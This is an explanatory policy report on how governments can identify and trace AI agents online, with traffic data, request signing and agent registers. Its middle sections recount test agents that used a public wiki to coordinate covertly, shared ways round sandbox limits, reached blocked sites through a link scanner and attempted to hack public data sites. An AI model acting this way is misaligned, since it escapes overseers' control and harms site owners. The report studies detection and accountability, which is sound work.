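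The agents weren't trying to hide their behaviour either. In the forum task, the researchers told them to type instead of pasting, and Claude's browser agent switched to separate keystrokes, so one sentence in a prompt changed an important part of its fingerprint. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could also add irregular pauses and false corrections. An agent that only fetches and reads a page may leave no typing or mouse movement to examine.

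### How much agent traffic sites received in 2026

Cloudflare publishes traffic measurements on its public Radar service, where *AI Insights* divides page requests by type of visitor. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive said that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content and people made 42.5%, as Tech Times reports in *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026).

The figure covers requests for web pages by every kind of bot, including search engines' crawlers, programs that copy prices and malicious bots, so it is not the share made by agents. It also leaves out streaming, gaming, email and app use, as VPNCentral explains in *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. Some coverage confused bot traffic with agent traffic, including Wheatley's (2026) article, headlined *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*. In September, Cloudflare's *The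 Internet has a second audience* (2026) again put automated traffic above half and called agents the fastest-growing part of it, though they could still be a small part.

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold, from a small base. Growth that large would, for example, take agents from one request in 10,000 to about 80 in 10,000. Crawlers that collect training data still made up 67.5% of the AI traffic that HUMAN measured, according to Fortune (2026).

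A single product can substantially change HUMAN's monthly totals. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that agent requests to the sites HUMAN protects were 2.6 times as high in October as in September, and about eight times as high as in August. Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent with its own browser, on 8 September. By October, Muse sent 59% of these requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. ChatGPT Agent's share fell from 28.5% to 15.9%, even though its traffic rose by 44%.

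Other measurements of Muse's share of agent traffic differ widely. HUMAN had earlier put it at 72% of daily agent requests. DataDome, a competitor, found that Muse sent 33% of requests from agent-driven browsers in September, but DataDome detected Muse only during the last nine days of the month. A company counts a new agent's visits as something else until it learns to recognise the agent, so part of a measured rise can come from better detection.

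The two companies' growth rates also differ. DataDome found that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter, according to Pogorelec's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). HUMAN's figures imply that this traffic roughly tripled between August and September. The companies protect different sites and probably define agents differently, so a government shouldn't combine their figures or treat either set as representative of the whole country.

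Request counts are also a poor measure of what agents accomplish. In October, 85% of the agent requests that HUMAN counted went to product and search pages, and 1.9% reached a checkout. AI-driven traffic to shops surged over the Black Friday weekend, but agents made under 1% of purchases, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026).

Meta's records are better than website logs for counting users. The company said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that about a quarter used it on any given day. No website could have worked out these figures from its logs, because the number of pages an agent opens for one person may range from two to two hundred.

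### How an agent signs a request

Detection is guesswork if the agent doesn't cooperate. An agent that does cooperate can prove which service it belongs to by adding a digital signature to each request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found only one product that did this, ChatGPT Agent. In the Lisbon booking, signing would work as follows:

1. The agent service creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret.
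2. It publishes the public key at a standard place on its own website.
3. When the agent asks the airline for a page, the service's software assembles a short message from parts of the request, such as the airline's domain name, the time and an expiry time. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for this message.
4. The software sends the request with the signature, a list of the parts it signed and a reference to the public key.
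5. The airline, or its content delivery network, looks up the public key. It assembles the same message from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
6. If the signature is valid, the airline applies its own rule for that service. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can open or refuse it.

In symbols, with m for the message and s for the signature:

s = Sign(private key, m)

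Verify(public key, m, s) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. If someone changes a signed part of the message in transit, the check fails. The expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a copied request.

A valid signature therefore proves that the request came from the service, unless someone has stolen its private key. It doesn't show who the user is, what the user asked for or whether the agent is following those instructions. The airline would learn that a particular company's agent was booking a seat, but not that an office manager in Leeds had set a limit of £180. If the service signs all its customers' requests with one key, requests from a fraudster's agent would have signatures as valid as those from hers.

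A signature helps investigators mainly by showing which company to approach. An IP address in a large cloud may belong to any of thousands of customers, but a signature identifies the service, and the company running it can then look for the account and any surviving logs. This works only if the website recorded the signature, which ordinary server logs may leave out.

Signing requests suits agents that run on their maker's machines. When an agent runs in the user's own browser, its maker can't safely give every copy the same private key, because a user could extract it. The maker could give each copy a separate key or sign requests on its own servers, but both take more work. Separate keys would also let websites recognise the same user across sites.

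Intermediaries make it harder to tell who is running an agent. Thousands of businesses may run agents on one platform, and a site may be able to identify only the platform. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as losing visibility of the user behind the agent. Lee and Becker propose that platforms add a line to each request naming the operator they are acting for, though sites would have to rely on the platform to name the operator accurately.

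The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web requests, in 2024. Web Bot Auth builds on it with rules for bots, such as where to find their keys. An IETF working group took up the proposal in 2025, and Wang and colleagues still called it "emerging" in May 2026, but companies already use it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the company keeps a list of signed agents and recognises them through Web Bot Auth.

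NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise software agents, and asked for comments. Two bills in Congress would give NIST more specific work on agents, and one of them sets a deadline.

### Three proposals for registers and inventories

A website can identify an agent service by its signature, and a government could use a register to find out who is responsible for the service. Proposals in the United States and Estonia differ in who would have to register and what they would have to disclose.

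Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and certify that they meet duties on privacy, security and loyalty to the user. Their agents would have to keep auditable records in real time. In return, large online platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft defined these platforms as social media, shopping, personal finance or AI services with more than 50 million US users a month.

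The FTC would therefore have a list of companies, not of agents or users. Under the draft, each provider would link its agents to the identities of the people who operate them, according to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers*. An investigator could find the provider in the register and then ask it for the operator's name. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules. NIST would choose or develop standards for checking an agent's identity, registration and actions.

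Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that the bill assumes agents will enter a platform through a separate interface, and does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. This is a large gap, because websites find those agents the hardest to recognise. The bill's purpose partly explains the gap. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill as consumer protection for online shopping, with more competition between agents as a second aim.

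Estonia's government has drafted plans for a shared register of AI agents. An individual could obtain an additional "agent code", linked to them in the register, so that the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The government first planned to let companies register too and to allow several agents per person, but it has since limited the first stage to individuals with one agent each.

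Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent wouldn't make it secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. If users gave wide powers to an agent with weaker protection, taking over the agent might be easier for an attacker than stealing the ID card.

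Ansper's objection is strong because a code is just a number. Unless the agent can prove its right to use the code, a criminal could copy it and leave a false trail to an innocent person. A signature could fix this, but only if users could keep the private key safe. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the State Chancellery had approved the draft by the deadline, but no ministry had.

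Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to write standards for organisations that use agents. Under these standards, each organisation would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of its agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. The bill would not create a government register. Gottheimer wants companies to know which agents are running on their networks and who is behind them. Sabin (2026) notes in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that other AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session.

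| | AI AGENT Act | Estonia's agent code | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers or keeps the list | Companies that provide agents | Individuals, with one agent each at first | Organisations that use agents |
| What the record contains | The provider and its certification | A code linked to a person | Every agent the organisation runs, with logs |
| Who holds it | FTC; the provider holds operators' identities | The state, in a shared register | Each organisation |
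| Compulsory? | Only for providers that want guaranteed access to large platforms | Appears voluntary | Voluntary for most, with pressure on federal contractors |
| Latest reported status | Before a Senate committee | Draft, without any ministry's approval by the October deadline | Introduced in the House |

Of the three, the inventories would probably help most after an incident, because they would record what individual agents did. But officials would have to know which organisation to ask. The FTC's list would be easy to search but would contain little about any particular agent. None of the three would show how many agents are running in a country.

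Governments may not need to build most of the tools for identifying and controlling agents themselves. Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that companies have good commercial reasons to develop them, because customers want agents that websites will accept. The only task he finds that clearly needs a government is providing a way to check that a user's official ID is genuine when an agent presents it.

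Companies have weaker reasons to build tools against failures that spread across the economy, such as an attack that hijacks every business using the same agent. Chan suggests a shared system could combine anonymised reports from different companies to find early signs of such a failure. For now, he recommends that governments mostly watch for problems, for example by having statistics agencies survey how many businesses in each sector use agents. He also warns that people may avoid government-built tools if they fear surveillance or censorship.

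### Would the agents that matter most register?

Criminals have no reason to put their agents on a government register. The usual reply, which has some merit, is that websites could refuse agents that don't identify themselves, so hidden agents would lose access to those sites. Lee and Becker write that Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's trusted status across all the sites the company serves, which they call "a deterrent with teeth". A shopping agent that most shops turned away would soon lose its customers.

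A website can refuse an unidentified agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits a day: 9,000 from people, 900 from agents that sign their requests and 100 from agents that don't. The signatures identify the 900, but the site still has to find the other 100 agents among 9,100 unsigned visits. A detector that caught one in seven of them would stop about 14. One that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of people would stop 99 agents and 90 people.

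Many harmful agents don't need a website's permission. The fraudster whose agents email pensioners from a £5 server could do so without visiting any site that checks signatures. An agent that has stolen someone's password can log in as that person. Refusing unsigned agents would work best against those that need to do ordinary business openly, but governments aren't worried about most of their operators.

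Some current rules discourage agents from identifying themselves. On 15 September, Cloudflare began to block agents by default on ad-supported pages of sites new to its network, because advertisers pay for human attention. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) notes that this affects tools people use to compare products. The block applies even to verified agents, so an agent that identifies itself is refused while one that passes for a person gets in. Site owners can change the setting, and Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) describes ways to give them more control over personal agents. The AI AGENT Act gives agents a better incentive to identify themselves, because it rewards registered agents with access.

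A site could catch more hidden agents by requiring every visitor to prove their identity. Chan's example is review sites, which might require a real-world ID for all reviews because they can't reliably tell which ones an AI wrote. People would then lose their anonymity because of agents they don't use. Losing it may be acceptable for restaurant reviews, but it would be a serious loss on a forum about domestic violence or a newspaper's page for anonymous tips.

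Users lose less privacy when sites refuse only unsigned agents, at least if they are customers of a large service. The service's signature identifies a visitor only as one of perhaps millions of customers. Somebody who runs their own agent and signs with their own key is much easier to track, since every site would receive the same key. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not work for anyone beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest private rate limiting, which would let a site cap the number of requests from each visitor without learning who the visitor is. That could prevent overload but wouldn't help anyone trace a crime.

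Competition could suffer too. Meta and OpenAI already send nearly nine in ten of the agent requests that HUMAN counts, and both can easily afford the signatures, certification and lawyers that a student with an open-source agent can't. Chan worries that companies might build identification systems that favour certain agents, though he sees no evidence of it yet. A shop could also cite security as a pretext for blocking an agent that finds its customers lower prices elsewhere. Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

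The AI AGENT Act would address part of this problem by requiring platforms to report refusals to the FTC and allowing providers to have those refusals reviewed. The reports would also give regulators a record they don't have now of which agents large platforms turn away and why. But if certification were expensive, the bill could still favour large providers.

These drawbacks would be much smaller if sites required identification only where they already need to know who a customer is, such as at a bank, a tax office or an airline's checkout. The office manager in Leeds has to give a passenger's name to buy the ticket, so a signature at that point would reveal little more about her. In HUMAN's October data, a rule for checkouts would have applied to about 2% of agent requests, and agents could have kept reading and comparing prices without identifying themselves. Such a rule would give investigators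 better records of agents that spend money, but it would do little about agents that break into systems, spread propaganda or write to pensioners.

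## Agent activity found in public web records

Most websites keep their logs private, but a few publish records that can show what agents did. Wikis, which visitors can edit, usually keep old versions of their pages for anyone to read. Some security services publish a report on every link users submit for checking, and web archives publish copies of the pages they fetch. From September 2026, outside researchers with no legal powers and no access to any AI company's systems used such records to find months of agent activity that no company had made public.

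### The message board on a German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public wikis. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, wrote it with three colleagues. Most of the activity was on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years.

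The researchers began looking for stray agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the researchers asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to when its developer had allowed it only to read. The model's answer included early wikis.

The agents were looking up statistics in timed tests, usually with five questions in a row. In one test, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then waited about 43 minutes. Later questions had deadlines of a few seconds, so it helped to know them in advance. Agents that were further along posted the questions and answers for the others. They also shared ways around the limits on their test environment. Nobody had told them to cooperate, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*.

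Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSEwiki on 24 May. They mostly posted lists of links until 16 June, when activity jumped and they began writing to one another. By then a moderator was deleting their pages. On 19 June an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few days of edits at the start of July.

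The moderator had started cleaning up on 2 June, three months before the researchers published their report. A site owner can therefore notice an agent's posts and remove them as spam without the public or the authorities learning that an agent wrote them.

### Posts, edits, names and agents

Published counts differ, partly because they cover different sites and periods. The figure of 18,000 covers several wikis. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts for DSEwiki alone. Willison's figure of about 13,000 edits covers only the week from 16 June. tbreak notes that Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributes all 18,000 posts to DSEwiki, which slightly overstates that wiki's total.

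The number of edits can also differ from the number of messages, because an agent could post several answers in one edit or make three edits to correct one answer. Some posts are missing from every count because DSEwiki reliably keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and another of the wikis reliably keeps only those of more than 100. For example, if an agent posted just the name of a state and the moderator then deleted the page, the answer could be lost.

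The posts carry more than 3,700 names, or about five posts per name, but the number of agents could be higher or lower because the agents chose the names themselves. One agent could use several names, and two could choose the same obvious one, such as OpenAIResearcher. Some agents impersonated the site's moderators. According to noze, each agent ran for less than an hour, so the same name on two different days would belong to two agents. Agents that read the answers without posting left no name. The wiki researchers had only the posts and the site's access records, not transcripts of the agents' work like those METR had in the Hugging Face case.

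Summaries can introduce further errors. The OECD runs an incident monitor with machine-written entries, at least two of which cover the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. Both years are wrong, and an official who compiled statistics from these entries would count the same incident twice.

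### Traces in a link scanner and a web archive

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, found more activity in the records of urlquery.net. This service lets people check suspicious links safely by opening them in its own browser and reporting what happens. Agents used it to reach parts of the web that their own environment blocked. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents about 30,000 scans that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026.

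The activity began by March 2026 at the latest, and perhaps as early as November 2025. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another as each failed. From mid-April onwards, thousands of requests used the last of these methods. Many were for data from the same sources that the wiki agents used, and the number of requests fell sharply on the day the wiki posts stopped. The evidence for November is weaker. It consists only of bursts of simpler searches for theme-park and Thai government statistics, which may have come from different agents.

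The scans also show attempts to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents had ordinary research tasks and turned to hacking when normal methods failed. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any attempt succeeded, but they couldn't see private scans. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites.

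Riley (2026) reports that a researcher linked 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents. Some of those scans may also be in Transluce's data, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

Transluce's second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages at users' request. It reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, an average of more than two per second. At least one request was a crude attempt to get past the filters on the site's database. It failed, and the department said it had observed no impact on its services.

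The same study found aggressive but less hostile searches of other government sites, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and agencies in five states. It found no case of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public. As with the wiki, the figures don't show how many agents were involved.

### Volunteers and a 48-hour investigation

The wiki researchers published their data, which let other people search for the same patterns elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent look for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. He belongs to the volunteer group Swarmchasers, which soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and many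 had no independent confirmation.

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. It also describes agent activity at Vanderbilt University, which publishes statistics on visits to its website. The statistics showed that agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times and had written their queries for FBI crime data into a log that anyone could read. The log also exposed somebody's access key to the FBI data. Public records can therefore reveal the private details of people who have nothing to do with the agents, and the wiki researchers tried to remove such details before they published their own data.

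Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then spent 48 hours searching public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had reached test versions of several websites, where organisations try out changes before release. As far as the investigators know, all the data on these test sites was public. But the records left by some of the agents' methods had been erased or were inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data.

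Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the company's first findings listed 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. A small team with no special access had taken a weekend to produce a useful list of organisations to warn. A government could easily afford the same work.

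### How the researchers identified OpenAI

The agents' names were the most obvious clue to who ran them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts on DSEwiki had names that referred to OpenAI. But anybody can choose any account name, so a prankster or a rival company's agents could have used the same ones.

Network addresses narrowed the search by showing that 98.5% of the DSEwiki edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other customers.

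The timing of visits to DSEwiki was better evidence than the names. The site publishes its visitors' addresses, and on 21 June people using addresses connected to OpenAI opened it for the first time. The agents stopped posting the next day, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had discovered the message board and shut the agents down. A prankster could have copied the names, but would have found it much harder to arrange visits from OpenAI's network just before the posts stopped.

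Even so, the attribution remained what Ars Technica calls an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it. The confirmation made other cases easier to attribute. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents because the targets, methods and dates matched. Without OpenAI's confirmation, those matches would have shown only that the same unknown party was probably behind the attempts and the wiki activity.

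In the Department of Education case, more than 10,000 requests, or about 5%, contained a tag beginning with "oai". A tag is as easy to fake as a name, but 99.6% of the tagged requests also had settings that matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of test questions from Google. The question is which of four US states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related bullying or harassment in 2017–18. Few people would look up those figures by chance, so the match is strong evidence that someone was testing or training agents.

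The match doesn't show whose agents they were, because any company can download the questions. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report on agents using MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, none of them OpenAI's. During public benchmark runs, these agents tried to get around a US environmental agency's registration and bot checks. The case that OpenAI's agents made the Department of Education requests therefore depends on the tags, the timing and the similarity to activity OpenAI had confirmed, as well as the matching question.

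### Cases that remain unattributed

Some activity looks like the work of agents but has no known operator. In May and June, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of them contained simple attacks. Cable and colleagues found the methods similar to those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. The table lists this case with the others.

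| Activity | Main evidence | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki posts | Names, addresses, timing | OpenAI, which confirmed it |
| Attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute | Targets, methods and dates shared with the wiki agents | Linked to the same agents |
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico | Similar methods in the same scanner | No direct link to the wiki agents |
| Department of Education requests | Tags, test question, timing | Probably OpenAI |
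| Library and Archives Canada requests | Similar methods, same archive | Not confidently attributed |
| Early searches, November 2025 | Some of the same data sources | Uncertain |
| Searches of five historical newspaper archives | Task-like pattern in urlquery.net scans | Unknown |
| Analysis of a jazz recording for a test question | Code spread across 42 web addresses | Unknown |

Most of the volunteers' sites also belong in the unknown group. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not find out who was running them.

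The prominence of OpenAI's agents in these findings is poor evidence that they misbehave more than other companies' agents. Many of the searches began with the names, phrases and targets of OpenAI's agents, so they were bound to turn up more activity by those agents. None of the searches would probably have detected agents that chose neutral names and used private services.

### From a website's log to an operator

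An authority with legal powers could go further than the researchers by demanding private records from one company after another. The table shows the usual steps.

| Record | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Website's log | The time of a request and the network address it came from | The owner has deleted the log, or the agent went through another service |
| Register of network addresses | The cloud company or internet provider that holds the address | The address belongs to a VPN or another service that hides the user |
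| Cloud company's records | The tenant, meaning the customer who rented the machine at that time | The tenant is a reseller, or gave a false name |
| Model provider's account and logs | Which account used the model, and perhaps the whole session | The logs have expired, or the agent ran an open-weight model |
| Agent company's records | The operator who set the task | The company kept no records, or somebody stole the operator's account |

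The link between the cloud company and the model provider is especially weak because the cloud company may not know which model its tenant's software called. The investigator may then have to ask the tenant, who could be the suspect. If the tenant won't say, flow records might still show regular connections to a particular model provider.

The wiki researchers could complete the first two steps because DSEwiki publishes its visitors' addresses. They couldn't get Microsoft's customer records, so they relied on names and timing. A court order to Microsoft might have identified the customer without guesswork.

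The Department of Education would have needed an extra step to trace the agents, because Arquivo.pt fetched the pages for them. The department's log would normally show the archive's address rather than the agents'. American investigators would have to ask an organisation in Portugal who had sent the requests before they could look for the cloud company. An agent that used two or three such services in a row could force investigators to deal with several countries.

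Each further record also reduces the chance of reaching the operator. Suppose, hypothetically, that an investigator has an 80% chance of getting each of the five records in the table, and that these chances are independent. The chance of getting all five is then:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one in three

With an intermediary such as the archive, it falls to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. But the chances are probably not independent. A careless user may leave good records everywhere, while a criminal who rents a server under a false name will probably be careful about the other records too.

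Delay makes the later steps harder because the relevant records may be gone. OpenAI normally keeps customers' prompts for 30 days, but Transluce published the Department of Education case 105 days after the requests. Investigators would also depend on how long the archive and the cloud company kept their records.

The operator of OpenAI's test agents was easier to identify than most, because OpenAI made the model, ran the agents and set their tasks. An investigator would need records from several companies to identify the fraudster behind the £5 server.

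### A detection plan from June 2026

Just before these discoveries, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. Its proposed methods draw on existing research and 14 expert interviews. The researchers could not test them on real cases because, they wrote, nobody had confirmed any. The paper is dated 23 June, the day after the posts on DSEwiki stopped.

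The paper lists 12 kinds of trace and argues for watching several at once:

- An agent's outputs may show that it is deceiving its user, doing far more than its task requires or using advanced methods for a trivial purpose.
- Infrastructure and spending may show unexpected connections, copies of an agent on new machines, or unusual bills for computing power.
- The context in which an organisation uses an agent may show that the agent has gradually taken on more than its managers intended. Budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings can provide evidence of this.

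Large bills, strange outputs and connections that nobody authorised each have innocent explanations, so it makes sense to consider them together. A large bill may just mean that a company has more customers, but all three together deserve a closer look.

The agent activity found in September supports the paper's advice on outputs. An agent that tries to break into a database to answer a question about school counsellors is using extreme methods for a trivial purpose. The paper also suggests looking for an agent's habits, such as its choice of websites or turns of phrase, which is roughly what Wiedermann-Möller did.

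The advice on infrastructure is harder to apply. Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to model providers the most reliable place to detect agents. That traffic might not have revealed OpenAI's test agents, because OpenAI controlled both the agents and the model, and the connections between them may never have crossed an outside network. Ordinary researchers also can't see who is sending data to a model provider, although the paper says its three main methods need no help from AI companies or security agencies. The paper compares monitoring this traffic to signals intelligence, which usually means intercepting communications.

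It also rates unexpected connections as hard to detect without a regulator's access. They were easier to find in 2026 because the agents happened to use a wiki, a scanner and an archive that publish their records. Investigators can't count on agents using such services again. Information about budgets and purchases probably wouldn't have helped, since a test inside OpenAI need not appear in any public filing.

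Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources should complement private records, because many of the most informative traces are in companies' logs. The wiki case fits this conclusion. Public data showed what the agents had posted and pointed to OpenAI. But the researchers still don't know whether the task was part of training or testing, and the agents' reasoning is in OpenAI's files.

### How much the public records miss

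OpenAI's own review suggests that outsiders found only part of the activity. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Asymmetric Security had listed 55 websites, though the two counts are not directly comparable because one organisation may own several websites. The data under review was more than 700 million times the size of Willison's 68-megabyte database of the wiki posts. Outsiders cannot check how much of OpenAI's data is relevant, and most of it may not be.

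Website owners can also find things that public records don't contain. After the first reports appeared, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems. It found attempted edits that never appeared on Wikipedia, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information from it. The foundation was concerned about how much effort the search had taken, and a school or small charity might not be able to attempt one.

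Public records did prompt that search, which may be their greatest value to a government. Investigators can use them to prove that agents were active on a particular site on a particular day, even when the company that ran the agents has said nothing, and other site owners can learn from them what to look for. The records don't show the full extent of the activity, because they omit private scans, deleted pages and all sites that don't publish their logs.

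Public web records can't show that the activity has stopped. The agents disappeared from DSEwiki on 22 June and came back briefly in July. Transluce found similar activity on urlquery.net as late as 16 September, a week before it published its data. If the urlquery.net scans stop after that, OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the agents may have moved to a service that doesn't publish its records. An official would need OpenAI's current logs to tell which.

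## Incident reporting: legal duties and missed cases

A government that can't search an AI company's logs can order the company to report serious problems it finds in them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring such reports, and in October 2026 the White House told AI companies to report too. But the state laws would not have required companies to report most of the year's known agent incidents. Governments and the public learned about those incidents because a company disclosed them voluntarily, or because a victim or an outside researcher noticed something wrong.

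### Who must report, and when

| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
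| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as California's | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | A yearly report by the office | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No general duty to publish | On paper since 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed the main high-risk rules |
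| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Model providers | Serious incidents; the code of practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | No general duty to publish | Yes, since August 2025 |
| US federal arrangements | AI companies | Rogue behaviour, breaches and hacks | Immediately | Federal officials | No rule announced | A demand without stated penalties, plus voluntary guidance |

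California's law uses the term "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out its four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves this for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
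- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone has been harmed. The report can be short, but it must include the date and nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). State officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public can't obtain it under California's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, so a website owner who finds an agent in their system could file one.

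New York's legislators first planned to base the trigger on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the final RAISE Act copies California's definition. From January, New York will therefore receive reports of the same narrow set of events as California, but faster.

The EU's AI Act has two reporting channels. The first covers high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. An agent that books flights, for example, would probably not be high-risk. The EU has also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so this channel probably won't produce many reports before then.

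The second channel applies to companies that provide the largest general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act requires them to report serious incidents but doesn't specify within how many days. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to file a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. The five-day category is the most useful for monitoring agents, because an agent can break into a company's computer systems without injuring anybody.

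### What Washington asked for in October

The federal arrangements began with a statement, not a law, on 9 October, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and put them right. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force described this as a national security obligation, but the statement set no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

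The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safety rules). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company might therefore obey a request that has little legal force.

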